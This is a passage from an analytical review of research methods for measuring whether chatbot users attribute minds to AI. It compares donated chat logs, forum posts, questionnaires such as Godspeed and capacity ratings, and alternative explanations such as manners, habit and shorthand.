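Suppose a woman sends a chatbot six messages. Two begin with "can you", one of them also contains "please", and the other four are short commands. Karnam and colleagues' method would flag two of the six messages, or 33 per cent. Shao and colleagues' method might label the whole conversation blunt and count no politeness. Later that day she writes on a forum that her chatbot "is so patient with me, he never gets annoyed", and a study of the forum would probably count that post as anthropomorphic. The results could differ in this way even if her view of the chatbot stayed the same all day.

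Even the politeness figures from the two chat studies, which look similar, can't be compared directly, because one counts messages and the other counts conversations. Politeness appeared in about 3.9 per cent of messages to ChatGPT and was the prevailing tone in 6.0 per cent of conversations with Claude. At the ChatGPT rate, about a fifth of six-message conversations would contain at least one polite message if those messages were scattered at random, but the share would be closer to 4 per cent if a few users were polite in every message. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how politeness clusters and how many polite words it takes for Clio to classify a conversation as polite.

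The samples differ too. Karnam and colleagues' rate gives more weight to donors who wrote more messages. Shao and colleagues sampled conversations, some of which may come from people who used Claude only once. Forum members are a much narrower group. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that communities about AI companions attract younger, more male and more emotionally avoidant people than communities about human relationships do.

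To compare the three kinds of writing fairly, researchers would need to apply the same rules to all three, using only markers that occur in each, and report results per person as well as per message.

### How unobtrusive are the data?

Of the main sources, donated chat histories come close to measuring people without their noticing. Karnam and colleagues' donors wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study, so it could not have influenced those messages. It could still have affected which conversations the researchers received, because people with embarrassing conversations may have declined to take part or deleted some of them before asking for their data. Those might be the conversations in which they confided most.

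Payment may have attracted a particular kind of donor. The researchers offered $5 for the conversations and $2 for a survey, with small extra payments for other files. $5 is little reason for someone to share two years of private messages about health and family.

Public collections have a different problem. WildChat contains about 4.7 million conversations from people who used OpenAI's models through another website, knowing that it would share what they wrote. Karnam and colleagues argue that this knowledge may have changed users' behaviour, an observer effect. They compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 turns and lasted 16.6 hours on average from first message to last, compared with 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours for the WildChat users.

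An observer effect could explain those differences, since people might keep personal conversations short if they know strangers will read them. But WildChat was also a different website, and people may have gone there for quick tasks while keeping their longer conversations on ChatGPT. The two sources aren't interchangeable, but the comparison doesn't establish that observation caused the differences.

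Company records avoid the problems of volunteering and observation because users don't have to sign up for anything. Shao and colleagues used such records, but they saw only what Clio released, after Anthropic had removed conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5 per cent). Restricting the researchers to Clio's output protected users' privacy but left the labels unchecked.

Forum posts are easier to check because anyone can read them. But people write them for other members, who share their interest, and may not expect a researcher to analyse how they talk about a partner.

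### Consent and private traits

The researchers explained the risks to the donors and got their explicit consent, but not the consent of the people the donors mentioned. GPT-4o detected personal data in 22 per cent of the turns, and information about family and friends was one of the most common kinds. If a man asks ChatGPT how to help his sister with her drinking, he can share those messages without her consent.

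To protect donors' privacy, Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with names and contact details, kept the data on secure servers, and chose an OpenAI model for the labelling so that no other company would receive the conversations.

Researchers can infer things from posts that the writers never meant to reveal, even when names are removed. *Illusions of Intimacy* linked companion communities with emotional avoidance, compulsive behaviour and social withdrawal. Bogucka and Quercia (2026) examined the roles that users gave their AI companions in 248,830 Reddit posts, and treated those roles as possible signs of behavioural addiction. Such findings about whole communities may help protect vulnerable users, but applying the same methods to one person would amount to an unrequested psychological assessment.

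A better measure of mind attribution would make this problem worse. If Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo are right that lonely people see more of a mind in things, an accurate score would be a clue to loneliness. A company could calculate it for every user from messages it already holds, then use it to offer them help or sell them a companion subscription. An inaccurate score could do harm too, for example by labeling someone who thanks everybody as emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

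Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for consent to infer specific traits, publishing only group results, and deleting individual scores. Karnam and colleagues will delete the donated conversations within three years of finishing the project. After that, nobody will be able to use better rules to count how many of the messages containing "you" treated ChatGPT as having a mind.

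## Do the words agree with what people say on questionnaires?

If a message like "you really get my sense of humour" means what it appears to mean, users who write it to a chatbot should be more likely than others to say on a questionnaire that the chatbot understands people. This would be evidence of convergent validity. To test this, researchers need a text score and a questionnaire score for the same people. They also need a questionnaire that is mainly about minds, which some popular ones are not.

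### What the questionnaires ask

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaires in 2009 to measure how people perceive robots. In the part on anthropomorphism, people rate a robot from 1 to 5 on five scales: fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and moving rigidly to moving elegantly. Researchers who study chatbots tend to drop the scale about movement, because a chatbot has no body. The score is the average of the answers, so someone who answers 4, 4, 1 and 3 on the other four scales gets a 3.

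The Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010, covers a much wider range of things. People answer questions such as "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Fifteen questions concern consciousness, free will, intentions, emotions or "a mind of its own" in animals, nature and technology, and the answers to these add up to a score between 0 and 150. Another 15 questions, on plainer qualities such as usefulness, do not count towards the score.

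A third approach, based on Gray, Gray and Wegner's work on mind perception, is to ask about mental capacities one at a time. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 Americans to rate how far ChatGPT has conscious experiences, from 1 ("clearly does not") to 100 ("clearly has"). Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people the same question and also asked about ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as guilt and relief. On average, people gave ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

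*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a longer list of 40 capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The 470 participants were American adults without specialised knowledge of AI. Chen and colleagues note that people find it hard to report accurately what they think AI fundamentally is, which is one reason researchers ask about specific capacities instead.

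| Questionnaire | What people judge | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godspeed, anthropomorphism part | One robot or chatbot | Machinelike or humanlike? | 1 to 5 |
| Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism | Animals, nature and technology in general | Does the average fish have free will? | 0 to 10 |
| Capacity ratings by Colombatto and colleagues | ChatGPT | Is ChatGPT capable of planning? | 1 to 100 |
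| Capacity ratings by Chen and colleagues | Large language models | Can they feel tired? | 1 to 7 |

### A general tendency or a judgement of one chatbot

The 2010 questionnaire measures a person's general tendency to see minds in things. Godspeed and the capacity ratings measure a person's judgement of one system or one kind of system. Someone can score high on one measure and low on the other, just as a generally anxious person may be calm around a particular dog.

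Some research on chatbots treats anthropomorphism as a trait of the user. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of chatbot apology 162 people preferred. They listed anthropomorphism and familiarity with AI among the individual characteristics that might shape those preferences. Treating anthropomorphism as a trait makes sense if the question is why two people react differently to the same apology.

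A judgement of the chatbot in question is a better check on a text score than a measure of someone's general disposition to see minds in things. A person could score high on disposition by crediting fish with emotions and the ocean with consciousness, while giving every machine a zero. The answer about fish might also reflect some knowledge of biology. We wouldn't expect this person's messages to a chatbot to treat it as having much of a mind, so a weak correlation between text and disposition would not be much evidence against the text score. To measure the disposition from text, researchers would need to see how someone writes about several kinds of thing, such as a car, a cat and a chatbot.

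### Problems with the questionnaires

Of the four Godspeed pairs used for chatbots, only "unconscious" and "conscious" is about the mind. A visitor to a wax museum could call a figure natural, lifelike and humanlike without believing it has thoughts. The person who answered 4, 4, 1 and 3 may similarly see a chatbot as natural and humanlike but not conscious, a distinction that is lost when the answers are averaged.

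*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, which has AI judges label humanlike behaviour in chatbots' replies, uses the same four pairs for two different purposes. In one part of the study, crowdworkers rated 290 conversations in which a language model played the user. The simulated user averaged 4.46 and the chatbots it talked to averaged 3.47, which the researchers took as evidence that the simulation was convincingly human. Elsewhere in the study, they used the questionnaire to measure how far people anthropomorphised a chatbot. A high score can therefore mean either that people think something imitates a person well or that they think it has a mind.

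Capacity ratings come from direct questions about the mind, but the questions can be leading. Only the lowest point on a 100-point scale means "not at all", so a careless answer will nearly always credit the AI with some of the capacity. Careless answers are not rare in online surveys. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people, about a sixth of those they recruited, for failing too many attention checks in a quiz that was part of the same study.

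The scale also affects the headline result. In the 2024 study, 67 per cent of respondents chose something above 1 for consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported this as most users thinking that AI is conscious, but that majority includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100. In the 2025 study, 57 per cent chose something above 1, but the median was only 6, so at least half the participants rated ChatGPT 6 or lower, near the bottom of the scale.

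People may also disagree about what "conscious" means. According to Live Science, the 2024 study's researchers thought that non-experts did not understand the term as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. But in the 2025 results, people's ratings of consciousness correlated more strongly with their ratings of experience than with their ratings of intelligence, which suggests that most of them had something like feelings in mind.

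People who sense a mind in ChatGPT but deny it are harder to detect. The share who chose 1 rose from 33 per cent to 43 per cent between the two surveys, which were 13 months apart. Fewer people may have seen a mind in ChatGPT by the second survey, or more people may have learned what they were supposed to say. The quiz was new in the 2025 study, but it is unlikely to explain the rise because people who took it before rating ChatGPT gave slightly higher ratings, if anything.

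Questionnaire answers can also change quickly. Chen and colleagues showed some participants a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions. These participants then attributed more mental capacities to the models than people who watched a video presenting the models as machines or tools, or who watched no video. The result held in a second study with 604 people nine months later. The video may have changed what people believed, or they may have repeated what they had just heard. Either way, ratings that can change after such a short video are an unreliable standard for judging two years of chat messages.

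The videos about machines and tools changed other answers, such as how much people trusted the models' output and how they felt about the models overall, but not the capacity ratings. The ratings therefore seem to measure more than whether people like or trust the technology. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, and it makes capacity ratings, despite their problems, a better standard for text scores than Godspeed.

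### What people know about AI

A useful measure should give different results for groups of people who can be expected to differ. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory implies that people who know how a machine works have less need to explain it as they would a person. In a 2026 study, Mara and colleagues showed laypeople and AI experts realistic excerpts from conversations with a language model. Human-IST's *Paper accepted at the CHI Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems* (2026), a summary from the institute of one of the researchers, reports that in both groups, people who knew more about AI anthropomorphised the model less, and that knowledge predicted anthropomorphism better than personality did.

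Laypeople who anthropomorphised the model more had stronger intentions to use it, while experts who anthropomorphised it more felt more discomfort. Perhaps experts who notice themselves seeing a mind in a language model regard it as a mistake. If so, they would also have more reason to deny it on a questionnaire, and some of the effect of knowledge could be on what people are willing to admit.

Live Science reports that in the 2024 study, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to credit it with some consciousness. The two findings are compatible, because a person can talk to a chatbot every evening for a year without knowing how it produces its replies. Researchers who ask only about "AI experience" may find nothing because they have combined familiarity and knowledge, which have opposite effects.

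When Yan and colleagues scored simulated users' messages, they found almost the reverse of Mara and colleagues' result. Personality traits such as extraversion had some of the largest effects on mind attribution, and AI-related characteristics had the smallest. Low AI knowledge raised mind attribution only slightly, and in a smaller sample this effect changed direction when they left out messages that repeated words from the persona description.

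The results may differ because questionnaires and wording measure different things. Learning how language models work could change what people say they believe about them, while an outgoing person might still chat to one as they would to anyone else. But Yan and colleagues' users were language models playing characters, and Mara and colleagues' participants judged other people's conversations, so the contrast is only a reason to measure questionnaire answers and wording in the same people.

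### A more humanlike chatbot and a less humanlike one

One experiment, reported in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used both a questionnaire and a text score with the same 1,101 people. The researchers randomly gave each person one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to behave as if it were sentient, with emotions, a body and a personal history, and to agree if a user suggested going for a run. They told the other to avoid the word "I", show no empathy and never claim to have feelings. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

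After chatting for 10 to 20 minutes, participants wrote at least three sentences about their impression of the chatbot and filled in the four Godspeed items. The researchers scored the descriptions with AnthroScore, which estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" where the writer mentions the AI. Both measures were higher for the humanlike version, as the researchers expected.

The Godspeed averages were 4.00 and 3.25, and the gap was not the same for every item:

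| Item (1 to 5) | More humanlike version | Less humanlike version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinelike or humanlike | 3.99 | 3.01 | 0.98 |
| Artificial or lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 | 0.91 |
| Unconscious or conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 | 0.60 |
| Fake or natural | 4.20 | 3.71 | 0.49 |

The answers on consciousness are surprisingly high. Even the version that disclaimed all feelings averaged 3.23, slightly over halfway up the scale, whereas ChatGPT averaged only 22 out of 100 in the 2025 survey. The different people and chatbots may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably matters too. In everyday English, "unconscious" describes someone who has fainted, and a chatbot that answers promptly does not seem unconscious in that sense.

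The researchers compared the groups with a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every person in one group with every person in the other. The test's statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the first person has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Groups of 565 and 536 give 302,840 pairs. For Godspeed, U was 213,636, so the person who had talked to the humanlike version scored higher in about 70.5 per cent of the pairs. Subtracting the other 29.5 per cent gives the effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.41. Zero would mean no difference between the groups, and 1 would mean no overlap.

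The AnthroScore result is harder to interpret because the reported figures, a U of 158,699 and a p-value below 0.05, may be inconsistent. If the researchers scored all 1,101 descriptions, that U means the humanlike group scored higher in only 52 per cent of pairs. The effect size would then be about 0.05 and the p-value about 0.17, which is not significant.

Fewer descriptions were probably scored, because AnthroScore needs a sentence that mentions the AI and so could not score a description such as "Very friendly and quick. Good advice. Would use again." The effect size depends heavily on the number of scored descriptions, which the paper does not give, so it cannot be calculated from the published figures. With 1,090 descriptions split evenly between the groups, the same U would be just about significant, with an effect size of about 0.07. With 1,000, the effect size would be about 0.27.

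For the median description of the humanlike version, the language model behind AnthroScore gave human pronouns four times the probability of non-human ones. For the other version, it gave them three times the probability. These ratios correspond to AnthroScores of about 1.4 and 1.1, whereas ordinary academic sentences about technology average around -3.

So people described even the chatbot without feelings in language that would suit a person. This may be partly because they were asked for an impression. People tend to answer that question by writing about manners, and "____ was polite and patient" fits "she" better than "it", whatever the writer thinks about machines.

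The researchers also don't report whether people with higher Godspeed scores wrote descriptions that scored higher, which is the comparison that matters most for convergent validity. A more humanlike chatbot can raise both scores even if the two are unrelated among people who used the same chatbot. If the difference between chatbots were the only thing connecting the two measures, their correlation across all participants would be only about 0.02 to 0.08 for the effect sizes above. The researchers have both scores for the same people, so they could calculate the correlation within each group.

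### What students wrote to Jill Watson

*Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021) compared each person's words with their questionnaire answers. The study looked at Jill Watson, a virtual teaching assistant that answered questions in the forum of a Georgia Tech online course. Jill Watson was much simpler than today's chatbots. It picked its answers from a prepared set about deadlines, exams and assignments, and began each with "Hi, happy to answer your question!" The nearly 400 students in the course could post questions to it for ten weeks.

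Every two weeks, students rated Jill Watson's anthropomorphism, intelligence and likeability on questions adapted from Godspeed. Wang and colleagues matched each rating with what the same student had posted in the preceding two weeks. They used regression on the resulting 551 pairs to test whether features of the writing predicted the ratings.

None of the language features involved words about minds. Students who used a wider variety of words per post, or more complex language, rated Jill Watson as less humanlike. Those whose questions more closely resembled its answers, or who wrote about a wider range of things, rated it as more humanlike. Students who used more positive wording rated it as more intelligent and likeable, but positive wording did not significantly predict how humanlike they rated it.

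The result for readability is unclear. Wang and colleagues say that students who wrote more readable questions found Jill Watson more humanlike. But their index estimates the school grade a reader needs to understand a text, so higher scores mean harder text. They do not mention reversing the index. If they didn't, their result means that students who wrote less readable questions found Jill Watson more humanlike.

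Most of these links may reflect how well Jill Watson worked more than what students thought of its mind. As Wang and colleagues suggest, a long and complicated question was probably more likely to get a useless answer, which would lower any rating. The resemblance between question and answer is practically a measure of whether the program understood the question.

The ratings support this reading. Anthropomorphism and intelligence ratings had a correlation of 0.74, and each feature was related in the same direction to all three ratings. Students who were pleased with Jill Watson seem to have rated it higher on everything. Their writing may therefore have predicted their overall opinion of it rather than anthropomorphism in particular.

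Wang and colleagues report that their models accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in anthropomorphism ratings and 95 per cent in likeability. These figures are implausibly high for predicting opinions from features like word count. The most likely explanation is that the models lacked an intercept, the constant that regression models normally contain, since neither the published equation nor the table of results includes one. Without an intercept, software often measures how much better the model does than a guess of zero for everybody. If ratings average 3 and typically vary by 1 point either way, guessing 3 for every student would account for 90 per cent of the variation by that standard.

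Ratings of anthropomorphism also differed significantly between the second and fifth surveys of the course, although Jill Watson could not learn. The students may have changed their minds, or some of those with the lowest opinions of Jill Watson may have stopped answering, since usable responses fell from 201 to 164 over the same period.

Some students asked Jill Watson about the meaning of life or about its favourite character in *Game of Thrones*. A program counting requests for the AI's view would presumably flag the second question. Wang and colleagues point out that everyone in the class could read the posts, so the students may have been trying to amuse one another.

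Phang and colleagues came closer to the comparison this field needs by linking the results of their classifier, which detects when users attribute human qualities to ChatGPT, to whether users considered it a friend. But people can call something a friend without thinking it has a mind, so a survey about mental capacities would be a stricter test.

### Why noisy scores correlate weakly

If someone runs that stricter test and finds a weak correlation of 0.24 between users' wording and their capacity ratings, the underlying relationship could still be twice as strong.

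Any score contains some random error. A user may be in a hurry on the day of the study, or tick 5 when she meant 4. For comparisons between people, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between them. With a reliability of 0.8, 80 per cent of the variation is real and the rest is noise. Noise in either score makes the two agree less, an effect called attenuation:

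observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.3 for the text score and 0.8 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.24.

A text measure can have a reliability of 0.3 even though Yan and colleagues' coders agreed at 0.90, because the 0.90 describes how consistently two people label the same message. A researcher comparing users also needs to know whether a person's messages give the same score from one week to the next, and they may not, even with perfect labelling. A user who spends Monday fixing a spreadsheet and Thursday complaining about a sister will write quite differently on the two days.

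Averaging over more messages makes the measure more reliable. The standard Spearman-Brown formula calculates the reliability of that average from the reliability of a single message. The table shows the results, assuming a single-message reliability of 0.05, a true correlation of 0.5 and a questionnaire reliability of 0.8.

| Messages per user | Reliability of the text score | Observed correlation |
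|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

The 0.05 is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that each message adds new information, which ten messages about the same spreadsheet do not. Still, the table suggests that three sentences about a chatbot, as in the 1,101-person experiment, are a weak basis for comparing individuals. Donated chat histories would be far better, since Karnam and colleagues' donors wrote about 2,750 messages each on average.

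Because of attenuation, even a perfect text score could account for no more than 80 per cent of the variation in people's answers to a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8. This is another reason to doubt the 85 to 95 per cent reported for Jill Watson.

Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. Dividing 0.24 by the square root of 0.3 × 0.8 gives about 0.5. This estimate depends on the reliabilities used. If the text score's reliability were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the estimate would be about 0.35. The correction also deals only with random error. Someone who tends to exaggerate may write gushing messages and choose extreme answers on a questionnaire, which would make the two scores agree for reasons unrelated to whether that person sees a mind in AI.

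Weak correlations also take a fair number of people to detect. Colombatto and colleagues calculated that they would need 193 participants for an 80 per cent chance of finding a correlation of 0.2. Studies with a few dozen users could easily miss a connection between wording and belief.

### A bad measure or two different things?

If the correlation stays low after correcting for noise, one of the measures may be bad, or how people treat a chatbot may have little to do with what they believe about it.

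People sometimes treat machines in ways that don't match what they say they believe. Nass and colleagues' participants, for example, denied a politeness that showed in their own ratings. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge have none. A questionnaire would record the acknowledgement and a text score the ascription, so the two would differ without either being wrong.

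The claim that the text score and the questionnaire measure two different things needs its own evidence, because the same claim could be used to defend a text score that measures nothing. The text score would first have to be stable, with the same users scoring high in different weeks and on different tasks. The questionnaire needs the same check. The University of Waterloo's account of the 2024 study mentions variation within the same people over time as a subject for future research.

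If both scores are stable, an experiment could try to change one without the other. Researchers could teach half of a group of users how language models work, then track their messages and their capacity ratings for a month. If the ratings fell and the wording stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the two are separate. Researchers could also test the opposite change with the companion video, which is known to raise the ratings, and nobody would need to mention minds in the conversations that followed.

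Researchers should also compare phrases about memory and planning with ratings of intelligence, and phrases about feelings with ratings of experience. People attributed nearly five times as much intelligence as experience to ChatGPT, so a count of phrases such as "you remembered" may have little to do with answers about pleasure or guilt.

If the questionnaire measures belief in a mind, the marker "it feels sad" should also predict the answers better than "what do you think?", which should do better than "please". If "please" did just as well as the others, the language and questionnaire scores would more likely both reflect how much people like the chatbot.

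## What else could make people write this way?

People who are polite to chatbots rarely say it is because the chatbot has a mind. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed about 1,000 adults in the United States and Britain. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67 per cent of the Americans who used AI said they were polite to it. Of those, 82 per cent said it was nice to be polite, whether to a human or an AI. The other 18 per cent wanted to be safe in case of an AI uprising. The two shares add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently could not choose other reasons, such as getting better results or not hurting the chatbot's feelings.

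Other markers also have everyday explanations. A user who writes "it wants" may be saving words, and one who writes "I love you" to a chatbot may be rehearsing a scene. To tell these users apart from those who believe the AI has a mind, researchers need situations in which the two groups would write differently.

### Manners and the hope of a better answer

Some people can't explain why they are polite to a chatbot. Researchers at the Nielsen Norman Group, a consultancy that studies how people use software, watched professionals and students use ChatGPT and asked them about their prompts. *The 4 Degrees of Anthropomorphism of Generative AI* (Gibbons) describes a participant who told the system "good morning" and "goodbye". When asked why, he struggled to answer and said, "I don't know." In *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots* (Schneier on Security, 2024), two writers recall typing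 "please" to ChatGPT, a word they had never said to a computer, even though they knew it was not a person.

Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports a poll of 2,189 British adults from July 2025. Of those who used AI tools, 67 per cent said they were always or sometimes polite to them. Sixty-four per cent of all Britons polled disagreed that AI can feel emotion. If users were as sceptical as Britons overall, at least 31 per cent of users must have been polite to something they thought had no emotions, because the two figures add up to 31 more than 100. Some of these people may still have thought AI could understand, which the question about emotion did not cover.

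Manners also vary a good deal between people doing the same kind of task. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) analysed the messages of 30 people who followed a recipe with help from a chat assistant. A hidden person operated the assistant and responded only when a cook asked for something. A linguist labelled each message for features such as thanks, praise and indirect requests, and a clustering program grouped the cooks by how often they used each feature. Sixteen were "hyper-efficient" and moved through the recipe with messages like "next". Seven were polite and engaged, and six asked many questions but were only moderately polite.

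The remaining cook, in a group of one, thanked the assistant, praised it and even apologised to it ("what is the quantity of it sorry?"), but never typed "please". If politeness had been measured by that word alone, this cook, the politest of the 30, would have scored the same as the curtest. Elsweiler and colleagues interpret this cook's style as a sign of treating the assistant more like a human than a machine. But they grouped people by raw counts of each feature, without adjusting for how much each person wrote, so some of the difference between groups may come from talkativeness.

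Habit can't be the whole explanation, because people would then treat an AI as they treat each other. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people do a series of written tasks with an AI, and found that politeness faded faster than it does between humans. A good test of habit would compare how the same person writes to different recipients. If someone writes "please" in most emails to colleagues and most messages to a chatbot, the politeness is probably habit. Habit is a less likely explanation for someone who is curt with colleagues but thanks the chatbot.

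Many people also think politeness makes a helpful output more likely, including 36 per cent in the Ipsos poll. Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers in 2026 for the company TripleTen, and one of them said that an AI is more likely to respond correctly to "please". Another said they didn't want to get into the habit of being rude, even to a robot.

The evidence that politeness improves a model's answers is mixed. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, collected 22,500 answers from five models, all now outdated. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11 per cent, but not consistently across models or languages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the link between tone and quality is not straightforward and changes from one generation of models to the next. Elsweiler and colleagues also simulated 18,000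 cooking conversations with three small models. Depending on the model, polite and engaged users got between 4 per cent fewer and 8 per cent more facts per recipe step than users who insulted the assistant.

Users who believe that politeness gets better answers may say "please" for that reason, whether or not they are right, and their politeness then wouldn't show that they see a mind in the AI. To test for this, researchers could show half of a group evidence that politeness makes no difference with the model they are using. If that half then said "please" less often while their beliefs about the AI's mind stayed the same, they had been using the word as a tactic. Researchers could also look at how conversations end, because a "thanks" after the last answer can't improve that answer.

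People can attribute some mind to an AI even when they talk to it this way as a tactic. One participant in the Nielsen Norman Group study praised ChatGPT so that it would register that she liked the result and remember the tone. She was crediting ChatGPT with a memory, but some chatbots do store facts about their users, so she may have meant only that it remembers as a phone remembers a number.

### What English requires

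"You" is the most common cue in the donated ChatGPT histories. It is hard to avoid in a full English question, but users can make a request without writing a full question. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) list several ways to make the same request, including "Can you translate this song?", "Translate the song", "translate song" and the lyrics alone.

Researchers compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked the labels. Requests phrased like "Can you translate this song?" fell from 83 to 51.

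Measuring such requests as a share of the prompts that asked for a task is more informative, because someone who asks "Who wrote this song?" has no reason to write "can you". By that measure, they fell from 12.6 to 7.6 per cent. Counting only the messages in which a writer had a choice removes much of the effect of grammar, and the same approach would help with pronouns and mental verbs. But it doesn't show why the writer chose one form over another. People may write "Translate song" simply because it is half as long as the full question.

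### "It wants" as a shorthand

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

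A person playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits and probably hasn't read its code, but can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. A chatbot user may reason the same way: "It wants to please me, so I won't tell it which answer I'm hoping for." The assumption helps the user predict what the chatbot will do, and the user can make it without taking a view on whether the chatbot feels anything.

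Whether such a user attributes a mind to the chatbot depends on what counts as having beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that if the intentional stance reliably predicts what a thing does, the thing really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover. On this view, a user who says "it wants" is speaking literally. Philosophers who think wanting requires more than predictable behaviour would call the phrase a figure of speech. A researcher doesn't have to settle the dispute, but should score the phrase as attributing agency and not experience.

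The shorthand is also convenient. To prepare plain versions of articles about AI, Hou and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the model answers" with "the model outputs an answer", but few people would choose the longer phrase in a hurried forum post.

A follow-up question could help researchers tell shorthand from a stronger belief. They could show people their own sentence, such as "it wants to please me", and ask whether "it was trained to give agreeable answers" means the same thing. People using shorthand should say that it does, and should reject the idea that the chatbot is disappointed when it fails to please. They may well also say that their satnav "wants" them to turn left.

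People can also use warmer language without believing that an AI has a mind. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika who formed deep attachments but denied that the AI had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

### Characters, jokes and pasted text

Gibbons sorts anthropomorphic behaviour into four degrees: courtesy, praise or scolding, role play, and companionship. Role play means telling ChatGPT to act as, say, a senior project manager. Gibbons ranks it above courtesy for emotional connection, but the participants' reasons for doing it sound more mundane. One called ChatGPT a "marketing specialist", then changed the title to "marketing expert" in the hope of getting a better plan. Another took his wording from a prompt template on YouTube.

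Once a user has set up a character, later messages could be addressed to either the character or the chatbot. "You know our budget" may be a remark to an imaginary project manager. In longer fiction, researchers could look for moments when users step out of the story. A user who breaks off to write "no, you've forgotten that she died in chapter two" is talking to the chatbot itself and says that it forgot.

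Jokes are harder to identify. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* quotes a social media user who wrote that anyone who skips "please" and "thanks" has "clearly never seen a sci-fi movie". Some of the people who said in Future's survey that they feared an uprising were presumably joking too, but they ticked the same box as those who meant it.

Humanlike wording in a prompt may also come from pasted text. Someone who wants help with an email may paste in "Thank you for your patience. What do you think?", which was meant for a colleague. In Šekrst and Karlić's samples, prompts with only pasted or raw material and no instruction rose from 38 to 75. Hou and colleagues told their LLM judge to count humanlike wording even in quotations and reported speech, and to add a note. Researchers who study chats could have the judge mark any text the user did not address to the assistant,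 then calculate the score with and without it.

### Picking up the chatbot's tone

One participant in the Nielsen Norman Group study said he used a conversational tone because ChatGPT was more conversational in return. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research on spoken conversations in which users moved towards the agent's style. Designers can also build voice assistants to encourage politeness. Mehta and colleagues describe a study in which assistants that gently corrected rude users made them more polite, although users who felt morally judged resisted.

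But people don't seem to copy everything an assistant does. The donors' conversational cues stayed about the same while ChatGPT's replies became more humanlike, and in a month-long trial, an engaging voice assistant did not clearly lead its users to use more emotional language. Perhaps people match an assistant's pace and pronouns more readily than its talk of feelings.

Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a warm or a plain assistant and then switching everyone to the plain one. Phrases copied from the warm assistant should disappear within a few messages. If the warm assistant had changed what people believed about chatbots, some of the difference between the groups should remain after the switch.

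### What 815 people wrote before and after reading about AI

People might also pick up humanlike wording from articles. Hou and colleagues tested this with Americans who had no background in computer science. Each participant read a seven- or eight-page packet of three shortened articles and answered questions before and after. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, leaving 815 of 900 responses.

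| Subject of the packet | Wording | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Large language models | Humanlike | 175 |
| Large language models | Plain | 162 |
| Recommendation systems | Humanlike | 191 |
| Recommendation systems | Plain | 190 |
| Dangers of AI | As published | 97 |

Recommendation systems are programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. To make the AI in an article seem more humanlike, Hou and colleagues used verbs associated with people ("AI is crafting content") or presented the AI as acting on its own rather than as a tool. They often did both.

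The humanlike wording barely affected attitudes. For example, readers of both packets about language models became more positive about AI's effect on society, by the same 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The alarming packet lowered that rating by 0.40 points and confidence in safety testing by 0.32.

Participants described a pictured chatbot conversation once before and once after reading, and the LLM judge counted the humanlike phrases. Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 for an effect means the data are five times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. On the scale they used, factors up to 3 are weak or inconclusive evidence, those above 3 moderate and those above 10 strong.

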